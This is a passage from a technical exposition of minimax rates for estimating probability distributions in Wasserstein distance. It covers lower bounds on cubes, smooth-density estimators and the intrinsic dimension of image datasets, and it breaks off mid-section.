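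We can find points that are farther apart by repeatedly choosing a point of the cube at a distance of at least ε from all the earlier ones, until no such point remains. The balls of radius ε around the chosen points then cover the cube, so the number of points is at least 1 divided by the volume of one ball. Setting that volume to 1/(2n) gives at least 2n points and a radius of at least 0.24 · √d · (2n)^(-1/d). The worst-case error of every estimator is therefore at least 0.015 · √d · (2n)^(-1/d), which matches the upper bound up to a constant that depends on neither n nor d.

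Smoothing or reweighting the sample therefore doesn't improve the worst-case rate, and neither does a cleverer neural network.

Singh and Póczos prove a lower bound for any space with a notion of distance. Let R(k) be the packing radius, the largest distance such that the space contains k points that are all at least that far apart. For every k up to 32n, the worst-case W_1 error of any estimator is at least a constant times

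R(k) · √((k − 1)/n)

The second factor is roughly the total error in the probabilities of k points after n draws, and the first is the least distance that misplaced mass has to travel. Their proof first shows that restricting an estimator to distributions on the k points at most doubles its error. It then uses Fano's inequality, which bounds the chance of picking the right candidate out of many, instead of Assouad's lemma.

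In the unit cube R(k) is about k^(-1/d), so we can see which k gives the strongest bound. For n = 1,000,000 and with constants ignored:

| d | k = 2 | k = 100 | k = 10,000 | k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.0011 | 0.0022 | 0.0046 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.0013 | 0.0063 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

For d = 1, the lower bound is strongest with two points, which give a rate of n^(-1/2), the same as for estimating a coin's bias. For d ≥ 3, the bound is strongest with as many points as there are samples.

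The theorem needs only distances, so it also covers spaces of functions. Singh and Póczos treat a picture as a brightness function on a square, with no fixed resolution, where the brightness at any two locations differs by at most the distance between them. They measure the distance between two pictures by the largest difference in brightness at any location. The best possible rate is (log n)^(-1/2), so halving the error means raising n to the fourth power, for example from a thousand samples to a trillion. They conclude that the distributions a successful image model can represent must form a far smaller class than all distributions.

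When the data are unbounded and may have heavy tails, comparing two distributions is enough to prove a lower bound. Assuming only that the average of ‖x‖^q is finite, Singh and Póczos compare a distribution that puts mass of order 1/n at distance n^(1/q) with one that puts twice that mass there. A sample from either may well contain no point from the tail, so every estimator has an error of order at least n^(1/q) · 1/n on one of the two. The empirical distribution's tail error has the same order.

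### The logarithm in dimension two

At d = 2, the table's bound is n^(-1/2) for every k. The empirical distribution's worst-case error is larger, of order (log n / n)^(1/2), but another estimator might do better. Singh and Póczos's upper and lower bounds differed by a factor of log n in this case, and they suspected that each was off by √(log n).

In October 2026, Park and colleagues proved the missing lower bound, which shows that the empirical distribution is rate-optimal in the plane too. Their proof tilts cells of every size at once. With k cells, the misplaced mass is about √(k/n) and has to travel about k^(-1/2), so each size contributes about n^(-1/2) to the error. If the signs of the tilts at different sizes are independent, the contributions add up like the steps of a random walk, as in the upper bound. There are about ½ log₂ n sizes, so the total error is larger than the contribution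 from one size by a factor of order √(log n).

The hard step is finding a Lipschitz function that detects the errors at all sizes. If we add up the cones for every size, the slope can grow as large as the number of sizes instead of its square root. Park and colleagues start from a function U, a sum of small bumps at every size with random signs, and define the density as 1 minus the sum of the second derivatives of U. The difference between two such functions is a natural test function for telling their densities apart. It is too steep in a few places, so they flatten it there. They compare the average fourth power of the slope with the average square to show that flattening loses little of the gap between the densities.

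### Images of 32 by 32 pixels

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3,072 coordinates. With a billion samples, n^(-1/d) ≈ 0.993, which is 0.7% less than with one sample. Halving n^(-1/d) takes 2^3072, or about 10^925, times as many samples. Stored images allow only 256 brightness levels per coordinate, so the set of possible images is finite and the error must eventually fall as fast as n^(-1/2). But this faster rate sets in only when n is comparable to the number of possible images, 256^3072, or about 10^7398.

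Like any rate, these figures don't determine the size of the error. The cube's diameter is √3072 ≈ 55.4, while the grid bound (1/16) · (2n)^(-1/d) for a billion samples is 0.062. An image moves that far if each brightness value changes by 0.0011, less than a third of the gap between two adjacent levels. So a lower bound that shrinks very slowly with n can still allow an error that nobody would see.

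The grid proof doesn't cover this case, because a grid with more than one cell has at least two cells along each side, which requires 2n ≥ 2^3072. We can repair the proof by taking the 2n points from the corners of the cube, which are at least 1 apart, but the resulting bound of 1/16 is no better. The bound from packing balls holds for every n, and at a billion samples it is 0.83, or 1.5% of the diameter.

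### A floor for small samples

Choosing corners that are far apart gives a much better bound. Chewi and colleagues do not cover this case, but their proof applies to it almost unchanged.

Two corners that differ in h coordinates are √h apart. We want many corners such that every two differ in at least d/4 coordinates, which makes them at least √d/2 apart. Fix one corner and draw another at random by tossing a fair coin for each coordinate. The number of coordinates in which they differ is d/2 on average, and by Hoeffding's inequality it falls below d/4 with probability at most e^(-d/8). So each corner we choose rules out at most a fraction e^(-d/8) of all corners, and we can choose at least e^(d/8) of them before we run out. (The usual Varshamov–Gilbert lemma, as lecture notes from CMU state it, supplies 2^(d/8) corners that differ in at least d/8 places, which would give a weaker floor.)

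If 2n is at most e^(d/8), we can put the 2n tilted masses on these corners. The cones now have height √d/4 and still don't overlap. The KL computation is the same as before, because it involves only the masses and not their locations. The lower bound is therefore (√d/2)/16, and

for every n up to e^(d/8)/2, every estimator has a worst-case error of at least √d/32

This lower bound is one thirty-second of the cube's diameter, and it doesn't shrink as n grows within that range. For d = 3,072, the range extends to about 3 × 10^166 samples and the lower bound is 1.73.

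In brightness terms, a distance of √d/32 is a change of about 8 levels out of 256 in every coordinate, which is still small. But most of that smallness comes from the quarter tilt, which is a poor choice when there are many more corners than samples. Take m pairs of corners instead of n, and let each pair put its whole mass of 1/m on one of its two corners. A draw from a pair reveals its sign, but a sample that misses the pair contains no information about it. The two distributions of the sample then overlap with probability (1 − 1/m)^n, the chance that no draw hits the pair. If all 2m corners are at least ε apart, the argument behind Assouad's lemma gives a worst-case error of at least

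(ε/2) · (1 − 1/m)^n

For a billion images of 32 by 32 pixels, we can use a trillion pairs of corners. Hoeffding's inequality shows that there is a set of more than two trillion corners, any two of which differ in at least 1,327 coordinates, so ε is about 36.4. A billion images miss a given pair with probability 0.999, so the lower bound on the error is about 18.2, a third of the diameter.

No point of the cube is farther than √d/2 ≈ 27.7 from its centre, the uniformly grey image. An estimator that ignores the data and always returns that image therefore never has an error above 27.7. The best worst-case error with a billion samples lies between 18.2 and 27.7, so in the worst case a billion images reduce the error by at most about a third compared with using none.

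### What the hard distributions look like

Every image that these distributions produce is a corner of the cube. Each red, green and blue value is either fully off or fully on, and neighbouring pixels have no visible relation, so the image looks like coloured static. The distribution is a list of a trillion such images, and knowing a billion of them does not help predict the rest. The theorem gives no lower bound for a particular distribution of photographs.

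The proof shows slightly more than the existence of one bad case. Assouad's lemma bounds the average error over all sign strings, so an estimator can't do well on most of the family and fail on a few members. But the family is designed for the proof. Chen, Guntuboyina and Zhang (2014) point out in *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* that the families behind minimax bounds are usually discrete and specially constructed, and that the bounds do not carry over to more general ways of drawing the truth at random.

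The proof also changes the family with n, using a longer list of images for larger samples. A list of a trillion images is hard to learn from a billion draws, but a hundred trillion draws would almost certainly include every image on it.

Assuming that the distribution has a density isn't enough to avoid the n^(-1/d) rate. Chewi and colleagues' hard distributions are made of point masses and have no density, but Park and colleagues construct hard distributions that all have densities. These densities can be arbitrarily close to uniform, for example within 1% everywhere. They are hard to estimate because they go up and down at the scale of the gaps between samples, and that scale shrinks as n grows.

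## Smooth densities

If we assume that the density does not rise and fall between one sample and the next, as the hard densities of Park and colleagues do, an estimator can pool the samples around a point to learn the density there. The standard way to state the assumption is to bound the density's derivatives up to some order s. For d ≥ 3, the best worst-case W_1 error then improves from order n^(-1/d) to order

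n^(-(1+s)/(d+2s))

At s = 0 this is the rate without smoothness assumptions, and it approaches n^(-1/2) as s grows. The improvement is large when s is comparable to d and slight when s is much smaller than d.

### What s measures

Smoothness limits the height of narrow ripples in the density. A ripple of width h and height η has a slope of about η/h, a second derivative of about η/h², and a derivative of order s of about η/h^s. If the derivative of order s is at most a constant L, the ripple's height is at most about L · h^s. With L = 1, a ripple of width 0.1 can be about 0.1 high at s = 1, but only 0.01 high at s = 2 and 10^(-10) at s = 10.

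The theorems use two families of densities. A Sobolev class contains the densities whose derivatives up to order s have a bounded average square, so a derivative can be large in a small region. A Besov class contains the densities whose difference from a copy shifted by about 2^(-j) shrinks about as fast as 2^(-js) as j grows. This definition also works when s is not a whole number.

In *Nonparametric Density Estimation with Adversarial Losses*, Singh, Uppal and colleagues (2018) proved matching upper and lower bounds for Sobolev classes. Park and colleagues state the rate for Besov classes without requiring the density to stay above or below any fixed value. In one and two dimensions, smoothness does not change the W_1 rate, because the error there does not come mainly from the finest scales.

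The table shows by how much n must grow to halve the error, if the error is exactly a constant times the rate:

| d | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 64 | 25 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 10^30 | 2 × 10^15 | 3 × 10^10 | 1,900 |
| 3,072 | 10^925 | 10^463 | 10^309 | 10^85 |

In high dimension, assuming that the density has one derivative roughly halves the number of digits in the factor by which the sample must grow to halve the error. At d = 3,072, that factor still has 463 digits.

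### An estimator that ignores fine detail

Chewi and colleagues derive the upper bound by writing densities as sums of waves. They work on a cube of side 2π in which a point leaving through one face re-enters through the opposite face. A density on this cube has one wave for each vector m of integers, with frequency ‖m‖ and weight φ(m), the average of e^(i⟨m,x⟩) under μ.

The estimator replaces φ(m) with the same average taken over the n samples for each frequency m up to a cut-off M, and with zero for higher frequencies. A wave of frequency M repeats every 2π/M, so the cut-off removes detail finer than about 1/M.

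The inequality that gave the correct rate in the plane also bounds the error here. W_1² is at most the sum, over all nonzero m, of the squared error in φ(m) divided by ‖m‖². This sum has two parts.

Below the cut-off M, the error comes from sampling. The squared error in each estimated Fourier coefficient is at most 1/n on average, and it is weighted by 1/‖m‖². The number of vectors m of length about r grows like r^(d−1), so the sum of these weights up to M grows like the sum of r^(d−3), which is of order M^(d−2) when d ≥ 3. Dividing by n and taking the square root gives a bound on the sampling error of order n^(-1/2) · M^(d/2 − 1).

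Above the cut-off, the estimator misses φ(m) entirely, and smoothness limits how much it misses. In terms of waves, the Sobolev condition says that the sum of ‖m‖^(2s) · |φ(m)|² is at most a constant. Every frequency above M satisfies

|φ(m)|² / ‖m‖² ≤ M^(-2(s+1)) · ‖m‖^(2s) · |φ(m)|²

so the missing waves contribute at most order M^(-(s+1)) to the error. Together,

E[W_1] ≤ C · [ n^(-1/2) · M^(d/2 − 1) + M^(-(s+1)) ]

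The two terms are equal when M = n^(1/(d+2s)), and both are then n^(-(1+s)/(d+2s)).

Take d = 10, s = 1 and a trillion samples, with constants ignored:

| Cut-off M | Sampling error | Truncation error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 16 | 0.066 | 0.004 |

The best cut-off is 10, which gives an error of 0.01. A cut-off of 16, about n^(1/d), resolves detail as fine as the spacing between samples and raises the error to that of the empirical distribution, n^(-1/10) ≈ 0.063.

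An estimate built as a sum of waves can be negative in places, which a density cannot be. Chewi and colleagues fix this by replacing the estimate with the nearest probability distribution. The true distribution is one of the candidates, so the nearest one is no farther from the estimate than the truth is, and by the triangle inequality the error at most doubles.

A cruder estimator also attains the optimal rate if s is at most 1. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) analyses the training points blurred with noise. Sampling from this estimator requires no training, since we just pick a training point at random and add Gaussian noise of width h. The two error terms are the same as before, with h in place of 1/M. Smoothness beyond s = 1 does not improve the rate, because noise of width h adds h² to the variance of each coordinate, which alone causes a W_1 error of order h². To do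 better, we would have to blur with weights that are negative in places and then correct any negative densities.

A batch of n generated points has the same n^(-1/d) limit on its accuracy as the training points themselves. We would need a batch of 10^20 points to represent the estimate in the example to within its own error of 0.01. Niles-Weed and Berthet (2019), in *Minimax estimation of smooth densities in Wasserstein distance*, analyze how much computation it takes to calculate Wasserstein distances from such batches.

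### Why no estimator does better

The lower bound uses Assouad's lemma again, with ripples in a density in place of tilted point masses. We divide the cube into cells of width h, start from the uniform density, and add one ripple to each cell. The ripple raises the density by η in one half of the cell and lowers it by η in the other, so the cell's total mass does not change. A hidden sign determines which half is raised.

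Smoothness limits the height η of the ripples to order h^s. A wrong sign causes a larger error when the ripples are taller, so we take the largest order allowed, η = h^s.

The signs also have to be hard to guess. Flipping one sign changes the density by about η in a region of volume h^d, which gives a KL divergence of order η² · h^d. For n samples the divergence is n times as large, so it stays bounded if n · h^(d+2s) is about 1. This gives h = n^(-1/(d+2s)), which equals 1/M when M is the best cut-off for the wave estimator.

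A wrong sign leaves a mass of about η · h^d in the wrong half of a cell, at a distance of about h from where it belongs. There are h^(-d) cells, and any estimator gets a constant fraction of them wrong on average. The total error is therefore of order

h^(-d) · η · h^d · h = η · h = h^(1+s) = n^(-(1+s)/(d+2s))

which matches the upper bound.

In the example with d = 10, s = 1 and a trillion samples, the ten billion cells have width 0.1 and hold 100 samples each on average. With ripples of height 0.1, one half of a cell contains 55 samples on average and the other 45, with a standard deviation of about 5. Guessing a ripple's sign from which half is fuller would be wrong in about one cell out of six. Narrower ripples would have to be lower and would cause less error, while the signs of wider ones would be easy to determine from the sample.

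*The Fundamental Limits of Valid Transport Map Estimation* (2026) shows that the smooth-density bound applies to learning any map that turns noise into data, not only the optimal transport map. This is because a good estimate of any such map would yield a good estimate of the distribution it produces. The bound therefore also applies to the map learned by rectified flow, which trains a network to move noise towards data along nearly straight paths.

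### One derivative better than the density itself

Statisticians more often measure the error of an estimated density in L², the square root of its average squared difference from the true density. The best rate for the L² error is n^(-s/(d+2s)). The best rate in W_1 has 1 + s instead of s in the numerator. For d = 10 and s = 1, the rate is n^(-2/12) in W_1 and n^(-1/12) in L².

The difference comes from the width of the ripples. A ripple of height η contributes η to the L² error whether it is wide or narrow. It contributes η · h to W_1, because the misplaced mass only has to move across the ripple's width h. In the wave calculation, this is the division by ‖m‖². Without it, the sampling error would be n^(-1/2) · M^(d/2) and the truncation error M^(-s), both larger by a factor of M. The division comes from the dual form of W_1, in which the test functions are Lipschitz with slope at most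 1, so their integrals against a fast oscillation are small.

Both terms change by the same factor, so the best cut-off is the same for both error measures. Singh and colleagues use this to choose the cut-off without knowing s in advance. Cross-validation, which tests each candidate cut-off on data left out of the fit, is a standard way to choose the cut-off for the L² error. They show that the cut-off it selects also attains the best rate for W_1.

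At s = 0 the L² rate is n^0, so without smoothness the density cannot be estimated in L². The W_1 error still shrinks, but slowly, as n^(-1/d).

### When the density can be zero

For higher orders of the Wasserstein distance, the rate also depends on whether the density can be zero. Niles-Weed and Berthet prove that W_p has the same rate as W_1 for every p if the density is at least some constant m > 0 everywhere on the cube. If the density may vanish and p ≥ 2, the rate is worse. For d − s ≥ 2p, no estimator can beat

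n^(-(1 + s/p)/(d + s))

For p = 2, s = 1 and d = 10, the exponent falls from 2/12 ≈ 0.167 to at best 1.5/11 ≈ 0.136, so halving the error takes at least about 160 times as many samples, up from 64 times.

The reason is that mass may have to cross empty regions. Suppose that 1% of the mass sits at the left end of a line of length 1 and should sit at the right end. If there is no mass between the ends, this 1% has to travel the whole way, and W_2 is √0.01 = 0.1. If the rest of the mass is spread evenly along the line, all of it can shift right by about 0.01, and W_2 is about 0.01. Many short moves thus give a much smaller W_2 than a few long ones. W_1 is about 0.01 in both cases, so it does not matter for W_1 whether the density vanishes.

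If the density between the ends is small but positive, moving mass from one end to the other shifts fewer points, and each has to move farther. Niles-Weed and Berthet's upper bound for W_2 contains a factor of m^(-1/2), where m is the lower bound on the density, so the factor grows without limit as m approaches zero.

The lower bound uses small islands of mass scattered over an otherwise empty part of the cube. Each island has width h and height h^s, and a hidden sign puts it in one of two places. A sample reveals the sign only if a point lands on the island. Each island has mass about h^(d+s), so it may well contain no sample points when n · h^(d+s) is about 1. The islands together have mass about h^s, and moving a constant fraction of it over a distance h gives a W_p distance of about h · (h^s)^(1/p). Substituting h = n^(-1/(d+s)) gives the rate above.

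Niles-Weed and Berthet use a histogram to match this bound up to a logarithmic factor, but only for s < 1. They suspect that the same rate holds for smoother densities but could not prove it. Later work often avoids the problem. For example, *Stability Bounds for Smooth Optimal Transport Maps and their Statistical Implications* (2025) considers only densities with a positive lower bound, for which the sharp rate is known.

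The assumption that the density is at least m > 0 everywhere on the unit cube fits pictures poorly. Nearly all of the cube's volume consists of images that look like static, so static would have probability at least about m. With m = 0.5, at least about half of the images drawn from the distribution would be static.

### 3,072 coordinates

The W_1 rate allows the density to vanish, so the remaining question is how much smoothness image data would need. With an exponent of 1/4, halving the error takes 16 times as many samples. Setting (1+s)/(d+2s) = 1/4 gives s = (d − 4)/2, which is 3 for d = 10 and 1,534 for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, where d = 3,072. Even an exponent of 1/10, where each halving takes 1,024 times as many samples, requires s to be about 383.

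We can easily give a distribution 1,534 derivatives by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one brightness level, 1/256, to every value of every image. The resulting density has derivatives of all orders, whatever the original distribution was. The noise moves an image by only about 0.22 on average, in a cube with a diameter of 55.4.

But noise can't make the distribution much easier to estimate. Anyone who has clean samples could add the noise themselves, so an estimator that did well on noisy samples would do equally well on clean ones, to within 0.22. On the lists of a trillion random corners, every estimator has a worst-case error of at least 18.2 after a billion clean samples. With noise, the worst-case error is therefore still at least about 18, a third of the diameter, although the densities are infinitely smooth.

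This does not contradict the rate, because the rate omits a constant that depends on L, the bound on the derivatives. The densities of the noisy lists peak at about 10^6160, compared with 1 for the uniform density, and the bound on their derivatives is at least as large. Smoothness helps at realistic sample sizes only if L is moderate.

L must be very large for photographs. The Sobolev condition also bounds the average square of the density itself by L², so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality a region of volume v has probability at most L · √v. Each colour channel of an image can be divided into pairs of horizontally adjacent pixels, 1,536 pairs in all. In almost any photograph, the two values differ by less than half of the brightness range in at least 90% of pairs. In a uniformly random image, each pair is that close with probability 3/4, independently of the others, so by a Chernoff bound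 the region where at least 90% of pairs are that close has volume at most 10^(-48). If photographs lie in this region with probability near 1, then L is at least about 10^24. Photographs have much more structure than this, so the true value would be far larger.

Most theorems in this area don't track how their constants depend on d. Chewi and colleagues leave them out to keep the bounds readable, and Niles-Weed and Berthet leave them to future work. Where researchers have looked, the dependence is usually steep:

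- *Smooth densities with growing d.* McDonald (2017), in *Minimax density estimation for growing dimension*, measures the error of the density itself and finds a rate of (d^d / n^s)^(1/(2s+d)). If we ignore the remaining constants, this falls below 1 only when n exceeds d^(d/s). At s = 2 that is 100,000 samples for d = 10, but 10^13 for d = 20 and 10^100 for d = 100. For the error to vanish, d has to grow slightly more slowly than log n.
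- *Smooth transport maps.* In *Minimax estimation of smooth optimal transport maps* (2019), the error bound contains a constant from the regularity assumptions, raised to a power that is proportional to d.
- *The transport cost between two smooth distributions.* The method of *A Dimension-free Computational Upper-bound for Smooth Optimal Transport Estimation* (2021) estimates this single number to precision ε from about ε^(-2) samples in any dimension, if the problem is smooth enough. The constant in front may still grow exponentially with d.

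The transport papers give upper bounds, so a better analysis might reduce their constants. But Chewi and colleagues note that an exponential constant is unavoidable for distributions blurred by a fixed amount of noise.

Image data may also have no density at all. For example, greyscale pictures stored in colour format have equal red, green and blue values at each pixel, so they all lie in a set of dimension d/3 that has zero volume inside the cube. A density would give that set probability zero, but every picture lies in it. Such a distribution belongs to none of the smoothness classes above, so the faster rates do not apply. It may still be smooth within the smaller set. Singh and colleagues thought in 2018 that images probably combine low intrinsic dimension with smoothness of this kind, and they listed using both together as an important open problem.

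## Data near a low-dimensional set

Greyscale images stored in colour format lie in a subspace of dimension d/3, and photographs may lie near a set of far lower dimension. If the data lie on a set of dimension k, the error of the empirical distribution in W_1 is of order n^(-1/k) for k ≥ 3, whatever d is. How much this helps with images depends on k. Published estimates of k for the same collection of handwritten digits include 7 and 152.

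### Counting balls

The dimension of a curved or irregular set can be defined by covering the set with balls. Let N(ε) be the smallest number of balls of diameter ε that cover it. Up to a constant factor, N(ε) is ε^(-1) for a line segment, ε^(-2) for a square and ε^(-k) for a k-dimensional cube. The Minkowski dimension extends k to other sets as the limit of log N(ε) / log(1/ε) when ε shrinks to zero, or the upper limit if the ratio keeps oscillating. It doesn't depend on the surrounding space, so a smooth curve has dimension 1 both in the plane and in a space of 12,288 dimensions.

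The dimension need not be a whole number. Suppose we remove the middle half of a line segment of length 1, then the middle half of each remaining piece, and so on. After j steps there are 2^j pieces of length 4^(-j), so the set that remains in the limit has dimension log 2 / log 4 = 1/2.

The dimension of the set can also differ from the number of parameters that describe the data. For example, a white square of side 1/2 sliding across a black background gives a one-parameter set of pictures, each a brightness function on the unit square. A shift by δ changes the brightness on two thin strips with a total area of δ, so the distance between the two pictures is √δ. A ball of diameter ε therefore covers only shifts of up to about ε². Covering all the pictures takes about ε^(-2) balls, so the set has dimension 2. With 1,000 pixels per side, a shift smaller than a pixel changes only the grey level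 of the edge pixels, in proportion to the shift, so the set looks one-dimensional at distances below about 0.03.

### Only occupied cells count

In the dyadic argument, the sampling error on a grid is at most the square root of the number of cells per sample. A cell that has no mass under μ never receives a sample, so its count is exactly right and we can leave it out. If the data set has diameter 1 and meets about 2^(ki) cells of grid i, the bound becomes

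E[W_1(μ_n, μ)] ≤ C · [ 2^(-J) + n^(-1/2) · Σ_{i=1..J} 2^(i(k/2 − 1)) ]

This is the earlier bound with k in place of d. The best choice of finest grid now has about n occupied cells, and the error is of order n^(-1/k) for k ≥ 3. With a million samples, n^(-1/k) is 0.01 for k = 3, while n^(-1/d) is 0.999 for d = 12,288.

Weed and Bach (2017) give the general version in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*. They build the nested cells from covering balls, because small cubes in high dimension have long diagonals. Their argument uses only distances, and d does not appear even in the constant.

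The constant depends on how large and how folded the set is. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, test their method on the curve (sin t, sin 2t, …, sin 100t) in 100 dimensions. The curve is one-dimensional, but it is about 2,600 long and so folded that two random points on it are typically only 10 apart. If we space 100 samples evenly along it, neighbouring samples are also about 10 apart, so at that sample size neighbours are about as far apart as unrelated points.

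### Rare data and the Wasserstein dimension

The Minkowski dimension depends on every region the data can reach, however improbable. Suppose one picture in a million is pure static. The static fills the cube, so the Minkowski dimension is d. But moving a millionth of the mass across the cube adds at most a millionth of the diameter to W_1, so we can ignore the static until the error is that small.

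Weed and Bach therefore define a dimension by counting balls after discarding some mass. For W_1, the upper Wasserstein dimension is the smallest t above 2 such that, for small ε, about ε^(-t) balls of diameter ε cover all but a mass of ε^(t/(t−2)). This exponent balances the discarded mass against the sampling error. If ε is chosen so that the discarded mass is n^(-1/t), the remaining mass occupies n^(1−2/t) cells, and the sampling error in their counts is √(n^(1−2/t)/n) = n^(-1/t). Even if all the discarded and miscounted mass had to cross the whole set, the error would still be of order n^(-1/t).

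If t is larger than the upper Wasserstein dimension, the expected error is at most a constant times n^(-1/t). Weed and Bach also define a lower Wasserstein dimension by discarding a fixed fraction of the mass, letting ε go to zero, and then letting the fraction go to zero. If t is smaller than this lower dimension, no distribution on n points comes closer to μ than a constant times n^(-1/t). Both dimensions equal the Minkowski dimension when the data have a density on a smooth compact surface, a convex set or a self-similar fractal, provided that its dimension is above 2.

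### Noise around the set

Camera noise moves pictures off any low-dimensional set, in all d directions. The noisy distribution has a density on the cube, so the error of the empirical distribution must eventually fall as slowly as n^(-1/d). Weed and Bach show that this slow rate begins only when n is large.

Let S be a k-dimensional set of diameter 1, and suppose that the data lie within a distance σ of it. If we enlarge the balls that cover S by σ on every side, they cover the data too. At scales coarser than σ, the noisy data therefore need about as many balls as S does. The dyadic argument uses no scale finer than n^(-1/k), so the noise makes no difference while n^(-1/k) is larger than σ, which means until n is about σ^(-k). (For Gaussian noise, the theorem has an extra logarithmic factor.)

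Suppose the data lie near a set of dimension k = 3 in a space of dimension d = 100, with noise of size σ = 0.01. Ignoring constants, the error is 0.1 with a thousand samples and 0.01 with a million. Up to that point, each halving of the error takes 8 times as many samples, but the next one takes about 2^100 times as many. At a million samples, the error is about as large as the distance the noise moves a single picture, so only the noise is left to learn.

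When k is large, no realistic sample is big enough to reach the slow phase. Noise that changes every value in a 32 by 32 colour image by one brightness level moves the image by about 1/256 of the cube's diameter. If k is 26, σ^(-k) is 256^26, about 4 × 10^62. Even with the theorem's constants and logarithm, the limit is above 10^36 samples. Noise of this size therefore does not explain why images are hard to learn from a billion samples.

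Similarly, if the data lie in m clusters, each within a ball of radius Δ, the error is of order √(m/n), as it would be for m single points, until n is about m/(4Δ²). Weed and Bach also prove that the rate can slow down as n grows on almost any schedule, depending on the distribution, so a fast rate at small n does not guarantee a fast rate later.

### The best that any estimator can do

The lower bound of Weed and Bach covers only distributions on n points, but an estimator may return other kinds of distributions. If the data lie on a k-dimensional face of the cube, with the other d − k coordinates fixed, we can apply the earlier theorem of Chewi and colleagues to the k coordinates that vary. For k ≥ 3, every estimator, even one designed for that face, then has a worst-case error of at least (1/16) · (2n)^(-1/k).

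*Minimax Lower Bounds for Estimating Distributions on Low-Dimensional Spaces* (Chakraborty, 2025) extends this to irregular sets. For W_1, the worst-case error of any estimator is at least of order n^(-1/(k−δ)) for every δ > 0, or n^(-1/2) if that is larger, where k is the lower Minkowski dimension, defined with the lower limit of the ratio instead of the upper one. When the two limits agree, the empirical distribution is rate-optimal up to the arbitrarily small δ in the exponent.

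The set's geometry affects the bound through the gaps between well-separated points. On a k-dimensional set, n points can be about n^(-1/k) apart. Singh and Póczos use these gaps in their packing bound, and *On the Statistical Properties of Generative Adversarial Models* (2024) gives a version for smoother test functions. Neural generative models can match the exponent too. *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (Chakraborty, Berthet and Bartlett, 2026) proves this for flow matching.

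Smoothness improves the rate on a low-dimensional set as it does on the cube, but the estimator usually has to find the set as well. Tang and Yang (2022), in *Minimax Rate of Distribution Estimation on Unknown Submanifold under Adversarial Losses*, work out what this costs. Their data lie on an unknown k-dimensional manifold, a set that looks like flat k-dimensional space from close up, as the surface of a sphere looks like a plane. The manifold has smoothness β > 1. The density, which measures probability per unit of area on the manifold, has smoothness s, where s is at most β − 1. Up to logarithmic factors, the minimax risk in W_1 is the largest of three terms:

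| Term | Source of the error |
|---|---|
| n^(-1/2) | Estimating a single average |
| n^(-(1+s)/(k+2s)) | Learning the density on a manifold that is already known |
| n^(-β/k) | Learning where the manifold lies |

The density term is the rate for smooth densities on the cube, with k in place of d. The manifold term comes from the gaps between samples, which are about h = n^(-1/k) wide. Inside a gap, a manifold of smoothness β can bulge to one side or the other by about h^β, and the samples don't determine which. A constant fraction of patches of this width contain no sample, so an estimator misplaces a constant fraction of the mass by about h^β = n^(-β/k).

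For W_1 the manifold term is never the largest. Since β is at least 1 + s, the manifold term's exponent β/k is at least (1+s)/k, which is at least the density term's exponent (1+s)/(k+2s). Not knowing the manifold therefore leaves the rate unchanged. With k = 26, s = 1 and β = 2, halving the density term takes 16,384 times as many samples, while halving the manifold term takes 8,192 times as many. The manifold term can dominate for distances whose test functions are rougher than Lipschitz functions, because those functions change more under a small displacement.

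*Measure estimation on manifolds* (2021) reaches the same conclusion with an explicit estimator for W_p. The method first estimates how area is spread over the unknown manifold, with an error of order (log n / n)^(β/k), and then smooths the sample along the estimated surface. The resulting estimator converges as fast as one built with the manifold already known. Together with Tang and Yang's bound, this largely answers the question of how to combine low dimension with smoothness, which Singh and colleagues listed as open in 2018.

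### Estimating k from neighbouring images

The number of samples within a distance r of a data point x grows like r^k. If T_j is the distance from x to its j-th nearest neighbour, then T_2/T_1 is typically about 2^(1/k). On a curve the second neighbour is about twice as far away as the first, but at k = 26 it is only about 2.7% farther. A standard estimator uses the first m neighbours:

k̂(x) = [ (1/(m−1)) · Σ_{j=1..m−1} log(T_m/T_j) ]^(-1)

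In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) applied it to standard image collections, including MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object) and ImageNet (larger photographs of many kinds of object). They averaged the inverse of k̂ over the images.

| Dataset | Coordinates d | m = 3 | m = 5 | m = 10 | m = 20 |
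|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

These values are much smaller than d. To check the method, Pope and colleagues used a GAN that turns 128 input numbers into a picture, and they fixed all but a few of the inputs at zero. The set of pictures it can produce then has at most as many dimensions as there are free inputs, because a network of this kind cannot raise the dimension. For pictures of basenji dogs generated with 10 free inputs, the estimates were near 10.

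The estimates stopped growing as the number of free inputs increased further. With 10,000 pictures, the highest estimates were 28 for 32 free inputs, 32 for 64 and 32 for 128. The true dimension for 128 inputs could be below 128, but it is unlikely to be the same as for 64. An estimate of about 30 is therefore compatible with a much larger dimension, and the ImageNet estimates are close to this range.

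In a second test, Pope and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 images so that the dimension was at least 256, but the estimates were 20 to 28. When the noise had 2,560 dimensions, the estimates were 136 to 197. They attribute the shortfall to a lack of samples. Other estimators that rely on distances between images give values from 7 to 96 for CIFAR-10, but Pope and colleagues found that these estimators failed on the basenji pictures with 10 free inputs.

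### Estimating k from a diffusion model

Stanczuk and colleagues estimate the dimension of the data manifold from a trained diffusion model. Its network approximates the score, the gradient of the log density of the noised data. Near the manifold, when the noise is low, this density rises most steeply towards the manifold, so the score points directly towards it. They prove this for data that lie exactly on a smooth compact manifold and have a smooth, positive density there.

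One method for estimating the manifold's dimension k adds a little noise to a data point 4d times and computes the network's score vector at each noisy copy. These vectors point almost entirely in the d − k directions perpendicular to the manifold. A singular value decomposition shows how strongly they vary in each of d directions. The estimate of k is the number of directions after the largest drop in the singular values, where the vectors almost vanish.

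Where the true dimension is known, this works much better than counting neighbours:

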